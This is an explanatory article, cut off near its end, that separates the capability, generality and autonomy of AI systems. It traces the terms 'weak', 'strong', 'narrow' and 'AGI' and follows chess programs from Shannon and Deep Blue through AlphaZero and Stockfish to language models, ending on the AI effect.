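# What "narrow AI" means, and how autonomy, artificial intelligence and generality differ

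## What do "narrow", "general" and "autonomous" say about an AI system?

Narrow AI is artificial intelligence that is competent at only one task or a few related tasks. Chess engines and spam filters are the usual examples. Its opposite is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks. Today's chatbots don't fit either description well. A third term, general-purpose AI, covers systems that do many distinct tasks competently, whether or not they match people at all of them. Artificial intelligence refers both to a research field that dates from the mid-1950s and to the techniques it has produced.

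People who call a system "just narrow AI" can mean several things at once: that it does only one job, that it isn't very clever, that someone controls it, or that it hardly counts as AI. These are answers to four different questions. How many different tasks can the system do competently? How well does it perform the tasks it can do? How far does it act without human direction, approval or intervention? Is it AI at all?

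The answer to the second question is the system's capability, the answer to the third is its generality, and the answer to the fourth is its autonomy. Some authors say "intelligence" instead of "capability". Authors fairly often distinguish capability from generality. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) builds on an earlier Google DeepMind framework in which "highly capable" and "highly general" are two requirements, and a system could meet one without the other. Authors less often treat autonomy separately.

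### Four familiar systems

| | Is it AI? | How capable is it? | How wide is its range? | How far does it act alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Most people would say no. | It reliably holds a room at a set temperature. | One task. | It switches the heating on and off for years with nobody approving each switch, though a person picks the temperature. |
| Chess engine | Yes by tradition, though many people now think of it as ordinary software. | It beats every human player. | Chess. | It picks its moves unaided, but only after someone sets up a game. |
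| Chatbot without tools | Yes. | Expert on some questions, poor on others. | Very wide: almost anything that people can put into text. | Hardly at all. It replies and waits, and a person has to act on the reply. |
| Self-driving car with nobody at the wheel | Yes. | It drives competently in the places and conditions its makers prepared it for. | Driving. | Very far. A passenger names the destination, and the car handles the traffic. |

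The thermostat acts alone more than the chatbot does, although the chatbot has a much wider range. The car and the chess engine are close in the range column but far apart in the last one. *Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* (2018) lists both self-driving cars and spam filters as "weak" or "narrow" AI. That is fair as a statement about range, since neither does anything outside its own job, but a reader would not learn from it that one of them steers a heavy vehicle along a public road.

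The words "without tools" matter in the chatbot's row. Burnell and colleagues point out that a modern AI system is more than a model, because developers deploy it with instructions and tools, and sometimes with the means to act on its surroundings or call other AI systems. If the chatbot had a web browser, an email account and permission to use them, the last answer in its row would change, even with the same underlying model. A system's access consists of the tools, accounts, data and physical controls it has.

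The first column is the least settled. According to Ben Goertzel's *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023), AI researchers have no clear consensus on what counts as AI. Linear regression (fitting a straight line to data) mostly doesn't count, nonlinear regression is borderline, and whether a simple neural network is AI or a fancy regression depends on whom you ask. Popular usage is looser. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) proposes the name "Zeitgeist AI" for the habit of calling anything digital AI, from statistics to apps to the whole internet. The boundary also shifts over time, partly because of the AI effect, the tendency to stop calling a technique AI once it becomes routine.

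### "Weak" and "strong" began as claims about minds

"Weak AI" is now a common synonym for "narrow AI", but the term originally described a view of what computers can contribute to the study of the mind. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle distinguished "weak" or "cautious" AI from "strong" AI. On the weak view, the computer is a powerful tool, useful for instance in stating hypotheses about the mind precisely and testing them. On the strong view, "the appropriately programmed computer really is a mind" that literally understands things, and its program also explains how people understand them. Searle objected only to the strong view.

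Searle's main example was a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories set in restaurants. In one story, a man gets a burnt hamburger and storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate the hamburger, but the program could answer "no", as a person would, because it stored a representation of how restaurant visits usually go. In today's terms the program was extremely narrow, yet according to Searle, supporters of *strong* AI claimed that it really understood the stories.

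Searle replied with a thought experiment known as the Chinese room. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing and an English rulebook that tells him how to match symbols to other symbols by shape alone. People outside pass in questions, and he follows the rules to pass back answers that nobody could tell from a native speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese. The man is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, so Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding. One standard objection is that the whole system of man, rulebook and paper understands Chinese, even though the man alone does not. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head, and he still would not understand Chinese.

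Philosophers have long disputed whether that answer succeeds, but the vocabulary doesn't depend on it. The range of subjects a program can handle plays no part in Searle's argument. His verdict would be the same if the rulebook grew until the man could answer questions about every subject. So on his terms a machine could match people at every task and still lack a mind, while someone who rejected his argument could credit a mind to a program that handled only restaurant stories. "Weak" and "strong" named positions that people hold about programs rather than levels of ability.

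*Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (2025) still uses the terms in that original sense, with "strong AI" meaning systems that actually have understanding and other mental states, and "weak AI" meaning the attempt only to simulate them.

### "Narrow" and "general"

The inventor and author Ray Kurzweil gave "strong" AI a second meaning by contrasting it with "narrow" AI. In an old interview, apparently from 1991, which TechRadar has revisited, he used "narrow" as an ordinary adjective, describing the AI of the day as able to "emulate human intelligence within a narrow domain". By 2005 he was using it as a label. *Advanced Human Intelligence* (Treder, 2005) quotes a Forbes essay in which Kurzweil defines "narrow" AI as "machine intelligence that equals or exceeds human intelligence for specific tasks" and "strong" AI as "machine intelligence with the full range of human intelligence".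 Both terms also appear in the contents list of his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), where a chapter on genetics, nanotechnology and robotics has a section called "Robotics: Strong AI". That section includes "A Narrow AI Sampler", which covers uses ranging from the military to medicine and sport.

Kurzweil's definition of "narrow" AI requires a system to equal or exceed human intelligence at its task, a condition that later writers mostly dropped. A chess program that lost to most club players would not qualify. His examples include software that flies and lands airplanes and software that guides autonomous weapons, so in 2005 the term already covered systems that act with little human direction.

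The term "artificial general intelligence" came out of a search for a book title. In his 2011 blog post *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Ben Goertzel recalls that "in 2002 or so" he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond, with the working title "Real AI". Goertzel thought this title too provocative because "narrow AI is also real AI in its own sense", as he said in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, a 2013 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He emailed friends for ideas, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence".

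The editors had considered Kurzweil's "strong AI" and saw two problems with it. Its natural opposite is "weak AI", which struck them as needlessly insulting to people who had built such things as Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Kurzweil avoided the insult by pairing "strong" with "narrow", but they found the pairing awkward. The other problem was that "strong AI" already had Searle's meaning. (Goertzel's own summary of that meaning is a little off. He describes it as the view that we should credit a mind to any system that behaves as if it had one, whereas Searle was writing about what running the right program amounts to.)

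Accounts of the term's origin differ in detail. Burnell and colleagues, whose co-authors include Legg, date his suggestion to 2001. *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (2023) states that Goertzel, Legg and Peter Voss coined the term together in 2002. Goertzel dates the book to 2005, while Burnell and colleagues cite it as 2007. Goertzel later learned that Mark Gubrud had already used the phrase in a 1997 article on future technology. The book and the conferences that followed it from 2006 spread the term.

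From early on, some definitions of AGI included autonomy as well as generality. The book's description, as Burnell and colleagues quote it, requires a system to solve varied problems in varied contexts and learn to solve new ones, which is generality, but also to have "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control". Gubrud's 1997 definition had no such requirement. It described systems that rival the human brain and that people could use wherever an operation would otherwise need human intelligence. Definitions of AGI still differ on whether they include autonomy.

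### How "weak" came to mean "narrow"

By the mid-2000s "strong AI" had two opposites, Searle's "weak AI" and Kurzweil's "narrow AI". Writers later treated the two as one, which was probably inevitable. *Challenges for an Ontology of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) gives "weak AI" and "narrow AI" as alternative names for task-specific applications, and "strong AI" and "AGI" as alternative names for the opposite category. *The Language Labyrinth* (2023) goes further and presents this merged division as the historical one.

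The confusion between being general-purpose and having a mind is easiest to see in McBride (2017). *Scientists in silico?* credits Searle with dividing AI into "strong", which it glosses as general-purpose, and "weak". It then quotes Searle's actual definition, in which strong AI really is a mind, and describes weak AI as a program with "a specific, reduced remit". In its example, a weak AI sorts pictures into cars, flowers and cats, while a strong AI does the same and also wonders how much the car costs. The example doesn't show whether the strong AI differs because it has an inner life or because it can think about prices as well as pictures.

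The merged term also produces some odd descriptions. McBride calls AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, a weak AI because it could not play chess unless a person reprogrammed it. The program was narrow, but after three days of training it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. A reader who takes "weak" at face value will underestimate what such a system can do.

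Merging these terms does more harm when people reason with them. Someone argues that a chatbot isn't conscious, so it is weak AI, so it is narrow AI, so it can do only a few things. The conclusion is false of any current chatbot, and the argument depends on changing the meaning of "weak" partway through. The reverse argument, that a system with a wide range of abilities is "strong" AI and therefore conscious, is just as bad. *AI Narrative Breakdown* includes the mix-up in its definitions. It recognises two kinds of AI, domain-specific systems and AGI, and describes AGI as possessing "creativity, motivation, consciousness, and emotions". A machine that did every intellectual job better than people but felt nothing would be neither domain-specific nor AGI on that description, yet it is what many people have in mind when they worry about AGI.

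### Narrow compared with what?

Early AI researchers had little use for the word "narrow" because, according to *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet*, "artificial intelligence" in 1955 meant machines with general abilities like ours. When that proved much harder than expected, the field drifted into solving one type of problem at a time. This approach came to be called "narrow AI", mostly by people who wanted to return to the original aim. For example, Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel's *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (2010) excludes "narrow-AI software" from its subject in the opening lines, using the term for the programs that already run trading systems, video games and fraud detection.

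"Narrow AI" is defined by contrast with artificial general intelligence (AGI), so it is vague where "AGI" is vague. In the 2023 paper, Goertzel calls it the historical antonym of AGI and describes it largely by what it lacks. A narrow system's intelligence is tied to a specific set of tasks. It can't apply what it has learned to very different contexts or interpret its task flexibly in light of the wider world. If its setting changes slightly, a person usually has to reprogram it. Goertzel adds that nothing real is completely general, including people, so narrow and general systems differ in degree.

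Whether large language models, the systems behind chatbots, count as narrow depends on what "narrow" is contrasted with. Goertzel judged the models of mid-2023 to be narrow because he thought they could not go far beyond tasks with examples on the internet, though he granted that their scope was broader than any individual human mind's. He suggested "closed-scope" as a better word, which seems right, since it is odd to call something narrow when it is broader than any person. Someone who simply counts the different tasks a model does well would call the same model general-purpose, even if they agreed with Goertzel on every test result.

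*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) reaches the same verdict as Goertzel for a different reason. It classes every AI system in production as narrow, including language models, because people have to keep adapting them to each new use by writing prompts, retraining them or connecting them to the right documents. On this view, a system that needs a hundred such interventions per deployment is narrower than one that needs ten. The number of interventions is useful to know, but it is closer to a measure of how much a system depends on people than of how many things it can do. A chatbot that helps with tax law, cooking and Python would count as narrow if a specialist had to set it up for each.

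*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) lists eight notions of generality used in machine learning. These include the variety of tasks a system performs, the ability to learn any task rather than perform many fixed ones, success on data unlike the training data, and the variety of inputs and outputs. Each gives "narrow" a slightly different meaning.

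Here, "narrow" and "general" describe the range of tasks a system performs well. A chatbot that does many distinct tasks well is general-purpose, even if people have to prompt it and it has never had a conscious experience. A driverless car is narrow, even if it can travel long distances without a human driver.

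## How did chess programs go from a test of intelligence to ordinary software?

Chess engines are now a standard example of narrow AI, but in the 1950s researchers expected much more from chess programs. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote the first paper on programming a computer to play chess. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), he conceded that the problem might have no practical importance, but he hoped that solving it would help people build machines that translate languages, route telephone calls and make logical deductions.

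Chess suited Shannon's purpose because its rules and goal are exact and it is neither trivial nor hopelessly hard. People also believed that playing it well took thinking. Shannon wrote that if a machine could do it, everyone would have to either admit "the possibility of a mechanized thinking" or "further restrict our concept of 'thinking'", and people generally came to do the latter.

Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who wrote a chess program called NSS in the late 1950s, argued in 1958 that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour. Simon had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world champion within ten years, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon*, but it took forty years.

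Researchers also compared chess with *Drosophila*, the fruit fly that geneticists use in research because its generations are short. People usually attribute the comparison to John McCarthy, a founder of AI, though McCarthy (1989) credited it to the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod. Ensmenger, in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, takes it to mean that chess was simple and familiar, yet could teach researchers about more complex systems.

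The most specific guess came from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, in a passage from his 1979 book that Davis quotes in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*. Hofstadter thought that no program that only played chess would ever beat everyone, and that any program that could would have general intelligence. He imagined that such a program might turn down a game by saying, "No, I'm bored with chess. Let's talk about poetry."

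### How a program chooses a move

In principle a computer could play perfect chess by following every line of play to the end of the game and working backwards. Shannon estimated that there are about 10¹²⁰ such lines from the starting position. A machine that checked one every microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. So a practical program looks only a few moves ahead, scores the resulting positions, and works backwards from the scores.

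The method for working backwards is called minimax. Suppose the program is playing White and has three possible moves, and Black has two possible replies to each. A high score is good for White.

| White's move | Score after Black's first reply | Score after Black's second reply | What the move is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | +5 | +3 |
| B | +2 | +9 | +2 |
| C | −1 | +8 | −1 |

Black wants a low score, so Black will pick the reply with the lowest one. That makes A worth +3, B worth +2 and C worth −1, so the program picks A, the highest of the three. It does not count on the +9 or +8, because a competent opponent would never allow them. To look further ahead, the program repeats these two steps, taking the lowest score wherever Black chooses and the highest wherever White chooses.

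Alpha-beta pruning gets the same answer by scoring four positions instead of six. The program examines A first and finds that it guarantees +3. It then examines B, where the first reply scores +2. Black can choose that reply, so B guarantees at most +2 and can't beat A. The program drops B without examining the position worth +9. For the same reason, it drops C after finding the reply that scores −1, without examining the one worth +8.

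The saving depends on the order in which the program tries the moves. If it had started with C, then B, then A, it would have had to score all six positions, because each move would have looked better than the one before. This is why engine programmers put so much effort into guessing which moves to try first. Shannon estimated that a typical position has about 30 legal moves. A search four turns deep then leads to 810,000 final positions, and with the best possible ordering alpha-beta needs to score only 1,799 of them.

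The scores come from an evaluation function, a formula that estimates how good a position is without looking further ahead. Shannon's example combines three quantities, each of them White's total minus Black's:

f = material − 0.5 × weak pawns + 0.1 × mobility

Material is the value of the pieces, with 9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or a knight, 1 for a pawn and 200 for the king. The king's value is set high enough to outweigh everything else. Shannon counted three kinds of weak pawn. Mobility is the number of legal moves. If White has an extra knight and Black has two extra pawns, White leads by 3 − 2 = +1 on material. If Black also has five more legal moves than White, the score falls to +0.5.

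Such a formula is misleading in the middle of an exchange. When White takes a queen and Black is about to take one back, White is nine points ahead for a single turn. Programs therefore keep searching until the captures are over, then apply the formula.

Minimax would also work for draughts, or for any other game in which two players take turns and both can see everything. The parts specific to chess are the rules and the evaluation function, and people wrote the evaluation function by hand for about half a century.

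### Deep Blue and the missing intelligence

Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, did all this very fast, evaluating 200 million positions per second with 32 processors, according to IBM's *Deep Blue*. In February 1996 it won its first game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but lost the match 4–2. IBM improved the evaluation function and the endgame databases, hired more grandmasters as advisers, and won the rematch 3.5–2.5 in May 1997.

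Korf (1997), in *Does Deep-Blue use AI?*, dates two of Deep Blue's techniques, alpha-beta pruning and the handmade evaluation function, to the 1950s. The main change since then was greater speed, along with decades of tuning.

Even within chess, Deep Blue could only produce the next move. Davis, writing after the 1996 match, pointed out that it could not answer "What is checkmate?" or work out whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one. He concluded that events had disproved Hofstadter's guess, but thought Hofstadter was right about something deeper. Kasparov had won in 1996 by stepping back from the game, finding the machine's weaknesses and exploiting them. Davis allowed that a later program might overcome even this strategy, and the next one did.

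In a 1996 New York Times story, which also ran in The Spokesman-Review as *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, Hofstadter said, "My God, I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." He still considered Kasparov a deep thinker, but he thought a machine could achieve the same result in a different way, which he compared to flying without flapping your wings. Changing his mind seems the right response to the evidence, at least as far as generality goes, because a chess program had all but refuted his earlier claim. He then moved his hopes to music and literature, which he believed needed a soul.

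The same story quoted two people who disagreed completely about Deep Blue. Simon said, "I would call what Deep Blue does thinking", because the program recognised useless lines and discarded them, as a human player does. John Searle, the philosopher behind the Chinese room, replied that a machine that beats people at chess matters no more than a pocket calculator that beats them at sums. Neither disputed what Deep Blue could do. Kasparov was closer to Simon's view. In *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence*, he dated his first glimpse of artificial intelligence to 4:45 p.m. on 10 February 1996, when the computer offered him a pawn in what he called an "extremely human move".

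IBM said on its website that Deep Blue did not use artificial intelligence, on a page preserved in *Deep Blue and human intelligence* (McCarty, 1997). IBM explained that earlier programs that tried to imitate human thinking had played badly, so Deep Blue's designers had relied on computing power and a simpler search. It also said that Deep Blue was less "intelligent" than the stupidest person.

Korf objected that IBM was treating AI as the imitation of human thought, when the field had always been broader. Chess was one of its original problems, and heuristic search was one of its first inventions. "If any technique deserves to be called AI, this one does," he wrote. He attributed IBM's answer partly to AI's poor reputation at the time. Deep Blue went to the Smithsonian after the rematch and was not improved further, but IBM now describes it differently. The company's history of the machine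 presents the victory as the herald of a future in which "supercomputers and artificial intelligence could simulate human thinking", and quotes Kasparov on having seen "something similar to an artificial intellect".

Some AI researchers were disappointed for another reason. Chess was still used as a test, but it no longer measured what the test's inventors wanted to know. In a review of Monty Newborn's book on computer chess, McCarthy complained that the field had concentrated on winning tournaments, as if geneticists had spent their time since 1910 breeding fruit flies for racing. There would have been some science, he wrote, "but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies."

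In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, McDermott (1997) admitted that after the 1996 match he had told his introductory AI class that computers would need many more years to challenge the best humans. When Deep Blue won a year later, he noticed many people rushing to explain that it was not actually intelligent.

### AlphaZero learns three games

Twenty years later, DeepMind removed the handmade evaluation function. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a program that started with the rules of a game and random play and learned everything else by playing against itself.

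AlphaZero's neural network takes in a position and gives each move a probability that reflects how promising it looks. It also outputs a number that predicts the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. These outputs guide a search that differs from minimax. The program explores many lines from the current position, favouring moves that the network rates highly and that the search hasn't yet tried often. It then chooses its move according to how often the search visited each one.

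When the game ends, training adjusts the network to reduce this quantity:

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the actual result, so the first term is large when the network predicted the result badly. In the second term, p stands for the network's move probabilities and π for those produced by the search. Because the search looks ahead, π is usually better than p, so training pulls p towards π. The last term keeps the network's parameters, θ, from growing too large. The improved network then guides a better search in the next game, which produces better training examples.

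DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's specialised processors to generate the training games. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, the leading conventional chess engine, after four hours of training. Once fully trained, it played 100 games against Stockfish, winning 28 and drawing the other 72. Stockfish had 64 processor threads but only 1 GB of memory for storing positions, so the exact margin may be misleading. AlphaZero examined only 80,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, but its network was much better at identifying which positions were worth examining.

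It also won 90 of 100 games of shogi, or Japanese chess, against the champion program Elmo, and 60 of 100 games of Go against an earlier DeepMind program. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning, describes AlphaZero as the first to show that a program can be "general *and* strong". This is true of the method, but Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy of the program for each game. Each copy was as narrow as Deep Blue, so the one that beat Stockfish could not play Go.

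The method's generality also had limits. People still supplied the rules and chose how to represent each game's board and moves. But the same learning algorithm, with almost the same settings, produced a champion in all three games. Adapting Deep Blue to shogi would have required experts to do a good deal of new programming.

AlphaZero learned without human games, so its training was independent of human knowledge. People sometimes call it more independent than earlier programs for this reason, but during a match it chose a move when it was its turn, as Deep Blue had.

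### Stockfish gets a neural network

Stockfish was still a classical engine when it lost to AlphaZero. Its evaluation function added up dozens of features that experts had chosen, such as king safety and trapped pieces, each with a carefully tuned weight. In August 2020 its developers added a neural network that could evaluate positions instead, and they kept the alpha-beta search. According to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, they trained the network on evaluations of millions of positions, each from a search of moderate depth.

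The network had to be fast, because an engine that examines tens of millions of positions per second has little time to score each one. NNUE stands for "efficiently updatable neural network". A chess move changes only a couple of squares, so the program recalculates only the parts of the network that those squares affect. Shogi programmers came up with the idea, and it works on the ordinary processor of a home computer.

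Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings. A player rated d points above an opponent can expect to score 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) per game, where a win counts as one and a draw as half. An 80-point lead gives an expected score of about 61%, and a 400-point lead gives about 91%. In a test of 60,000 fast games, the version of Stockfish with the network won 24,193 and lost 8,543 against the version without it, a gain of about 93 rating points. Stockfish 12, the first full release with the network, typically won at least ten times as many pairs of games as it lost against its predecessor. Stockfish 14 was at least 400 points stronger than the version from 2016.

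Hardly anyone outside computer chess noticed that Stockfish, the most popular engine, had become a machine-learning system. It had the same name, ran on the same computers and did the same job. Chess journalists noticed but kept the old vocabulary. SamCopeland's *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement* reported the change and still introduced Stockfish as the strongest "traditional" engine.

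### Networks that don't search, and models that talk

Another line of work kept the network but dropped the search. The transformer, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots, can learn chess from positions and games. It takes in the current position and produces a probability for each move, and the program plays a move with a high probability without trying out the opponent's replies.

Neural networks can play chess surprisingly well without search. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) estimates the strength of a Google DeepMind transformer at 2682 Elo and that of its own model, a Llama language model retrained on chess, at 2630, both grandmaster-level ratings. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) reports that the network in a recent version of Leela Chess Zero, an engine that volunteers modelled on AlphaZero, plays at a near-superhuman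 level without search. However, researchers have found signs of upcoming moves in that network's internal activity, so it seems to do some of the looking ahead internally.

All these transformers are specialized for chess. General-purpose language models, which learn mainly from text, were terrible at the game for years. An early attempt with GPT-2, a 2019 language model, lost every game against Stockfish's weakest setting because it kept making illegal moves.

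Even in late 2025, language models played chess poorly. In *LLM CHESS*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) had them play against an opponent that chose its moves at random. On each turn, a model could look at the board, ask for a list of legal moves, or make a move. Models without special training for step-by-step reasoning won 0.7% of their games on average, and lost most of them by failing to follow the instructions. Reasoning models won 45%. OpenAI's o3 beat the random player in all 30 games at its medium setting. At a lower setting, it also played a chess engine at several levels and earned a rating of about 758 on the Chess.com scale, slightly above the site's average user.

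A year later, in October 2026, Bhaskar and colleagues had several models play 32 games each against engines of known strength. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 2071 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 2201 on the scale of Lichess, another chess website. Those are strong amateur ratings; the median grandmaster has 2730 on that scale. The difference between 758 and 2201 doesn't measure a year's progress, because the websites' scales differ and so did the set-ups. Kolasani and colleagues showed the models no record of earlier moves, and found that performance varied widely with the format of the conversation. Still, a model that plays at 2201 is far stronger than one that struggles against random moves.

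Newer models have since overtaken both. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports a tournament of 39 language models held in November 2026. In chess, Gemini 4 Carbon was rated 1648, GPT-6 Astra 1437 and Claude Fable 5.2 1315. These ratings are not comparable with human ratings, because the scale sets the weakest model at zero. Based on the difference in their ratings, Gemini 4 Carbon would be expected to score about 77% of the points against GPT-6 Astra.

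All 39 models also played seven other games, including draughts and a bargaining game, and many played poker and a word-association game. AlphaZero needed a separately trained copy for each of its three games, whereas Gemini 4 Carbon, which led the combined ranking, played at least eight games as the same model. It can also write a letter or a computer program and talk about poetry, so it comes closer to Hofstadter's imagined player than any chess engine does.

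Contrary to what Hofstadter expected, the best chess players are still specialized programs, and general-purpose models learned the game late. Bhaskar and colleagues built a hybrid called QUEEN by connecting a small language model to the Leela chess network. After further training, QUEEN reached a rating of 2697, well above the general-purpose models, and it can explain its moves in English. When they removed the Leela network from an early version, its rating fell from 1782 to 514, so most of that version's playing strength came from Leela.

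### What changed, and what only changed its name

| | What else can the same system do? | What does it do without a person? |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | Nothing. | Chooses each move in a game that people set up. Experts wrote and tuned its evaluation function. |
| AlphaZero | Nothing, though the same training method also produced Go and shogi players. | Chooses each move. It also learned to judge positions without human examples. |
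| Stockfish since 2020 | Nothing. | Chooses a move or analyses a position on request. Developers train the network and test each change. |
| Chess transformer without search | Nothing, unless someone connects it to another model. | Returns a move for each position it receives. |
| General-purpose language model | Play many other games, and do a wide range of work with text and code. | Chooses each move. In some tests it also has to request the board and submit the move in the right form. |

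Today's Stockfish is far stronger than Deep Blue, but it still only plays chess. The range of tasks widened only with language models, which at first played chess far worse. Autonomy during a game has barely changed since 1997, because playing chess requires so little of it. Language models could in principle do more, including cheat, if they had access to the computer running the game, but that would depend on their access rather than their chess skill.

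The label "AI" has not closely tracked what programs can do. If Deep Blue were switched on today, it would still examine 200 million positions per second and still be unable to define checkmate. Kasparov saw it as a glimpse of artificial intelligence. IBM said in 1997 that it wasn't AI but now presents it as part of AI's history. Guidance on the European Union's AI Act gives a chess program of this older type as an example of software outside the legal definition of AI. Yet almost everyone would call a language model AI, even if it loses to Stockfish at chess nearly every time.

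Stockfish is the odder case because its technology did change, becoming more like AI even as people came to see chess programs as ordinary software. Arthur Samuel's early draughts program, which featured prominently in the first AI textbooks, improved with experience. The top chess engines then did without learning for decades, and chess came to look like plain calculation. Since 2020, Stockfish has contained a trained neural network, but many of the people who use it to check their games still think of it as ordinary software.

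## Why do the meanings of "AI" and "narrow AI" keep moving?

People use the term "the AI effect" for almost any change in what counts as AI, but there are several kinds of change. People stop calling some techniques AI. They decide that a task which seemed to need general intelligence needs only narrow AI. Since ChatGPT's release, they have also reclassified language models from narrow to general-purpose, and marketing departments have applied the "AI" label to software that would not have had it ten years earlier.

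### Out of AI, down to narrow, up to general

The philosopher Nick Bostrom told CNN in 2006 that once something becomes useful and common enough, people stop labelling it AI. In 1961 James Slagle, a student of the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky at MIT, wrote his doctoral thesis on a program that solved integrals from freshman calculus, which was plainly AI research at the time. Students now use computer algebra software for their integrals, and few think of it as AI. Reading printed text and recognising speech were also core problems in AI before companies sold software for them as ordinary products.

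People demote a system to "narrow" AI when they revise their view of its task rather than its technique. In *Reframing the "AI Effect"*, Bailey quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who wrote in Wired in 2014 that people would once have said "only a superintelligent AI" could drive a car or win at chess or the quiz show Jeopardy! IBM's Watson had beaten two Jeopardy! champions in 2011, and hardly anyone concluded that it had general intelligence. People still considered Watson AI, but they now thought the quiz took less intelligence than they had supposed. Chess programs went through both changes, as people came to see them first as narrow AI and then, in many cases, as ordinary software.

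Language models have moved the other way. For decades nearly every AI system in use did one job, so authors could safely write that all existing AI was narrow. Many kept writing it after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In a 2023 explainer on the types of AI, IBM stated that narrow AI was the only type that existed. It counted ChatGPT as narrow because it was limited to the single task of text-based chat, although a system can do many different tasks through text chat. Goertzel also called that year's models narrow, though for a better reason, and *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* still applied the word to language models in 2026.

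Others said the same generation of models was already AGI. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig made this claim in October 2023 in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, an essay for the magazine Noema. Between these two positions, Microsoft researchers reported "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4, and Google DeepMind rated the leading chatbots "Emerging AGI", the first level of AGI on its scale.

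*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) notes that both sides of the "sparks" dispute largely agreed on what the model had done but disagreed on whether it counted as general intelligence. The paper also examines the strong claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Of the five ways of measuring AGI it applies, only the performance-based one supports the claim.

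Marketing has stretched "AI" to cover things that contain little of it. In 2019 the London investment firm MMC Ventures examined 2,830 European start-ups that were supposed to be AI companies and found no evidence in about 40% of them that AI mattered to the product. Other people had often classified the start-ups that way, but the start-ups had little reason to object, because MMC found that companies with the AI label attracted between 15% and 50% more funding than other software companies.

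Only one of these changes, the promotion of language models, followed a large increase in what a single system could do. Computer algebra systems, for example, were just as good at integrals after people stopped calling them AI.

### "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet"

This is the usual slogan for the AI effect. It comes from Hofstadter's 1979 book, in which he also guessed that a champion chess program would have general intelligence. Hofstadter called it Tesler's Theorem, after the computer scientist Larry Tesler. Tesler later wrote on his CV that he had actually said, around 1970, "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet".

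Hofstadter's version is about a research field, and taken literally it is false, because AI textbooks cover many things that machines have already done, such as alpha-beta pruning. Tesler's version is about people. He added that many people define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, and so conclude that whatever a machine or an animal can do must be something other than intelligence. A person could hold that opinion and still call Deep Blue AI.

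Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, told Wired in 2002 that each time researchers figure out a piece of intelligence, it stops seeming magical and people say it is just computation. His explanation doesn't depend on wounded pride, and it fits chess well. Anyone who has worked through a minimax table can see how the program gets its move, and nothing in the table looks obviously like insight. The explanation fits language models less well, because plenty of people say that a large model is only predicting the next word even though nobody can trace in detail how it reaches most of its answers. Perhaps a rough idea of how a system was trained is enough to remove the mystery, or perhaps people who want to dismiss a machine will use whatever explanation is available.

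In *Machines Who Think*, Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI, described a more institutional process. Other fields absorb AI's successes, which leaves AI researchers with the problems they haven't solved. She called this an "odd paradox". For example, working speech recognisers become part of the telephone industry, and fraud detectors become part of banking. This can happen without anyone changing their mind about intelligence. It explains why software stops being counted as AI, but not why people came to think that chess needs no general intelligence.

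Money explains some of the other changes in how people use the term. AI went through funding slumps, known as AI winters, in the mid-1970s and again from the late 1980s. John Markoff reported in the New York Times in 2005 that at the low point some computer scientists and engineers had avoided the term for fear of looking like wild-eyed dreamers. Korf suspected that IBM had the same motive when it denied in 1997 that Deep Blue used AI. Once investors returned, start-ups displayed the term in response to the same financial incentive that had led researchers to avoid it.

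The remaining explanation is Tesler's own, that people are protecting what makes them special. The computer scientist Michael Kearns similarly suggested in 2004 that people are trying to keep a special role for humans. This motive is easier to accuse an opponent of than to check, but two psychologists have tried to check it.

### What people do when they read about AI

Benoît Monin and Erik Santoro became interested in the question when DeepMind's AlphaGo was beating the world's best Go players. They noticed that people talking about the victories sounded defensive and kept turning to what the program couldn't do (Simmons, 2023, *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI, What Does It Mean to Be Human?*).

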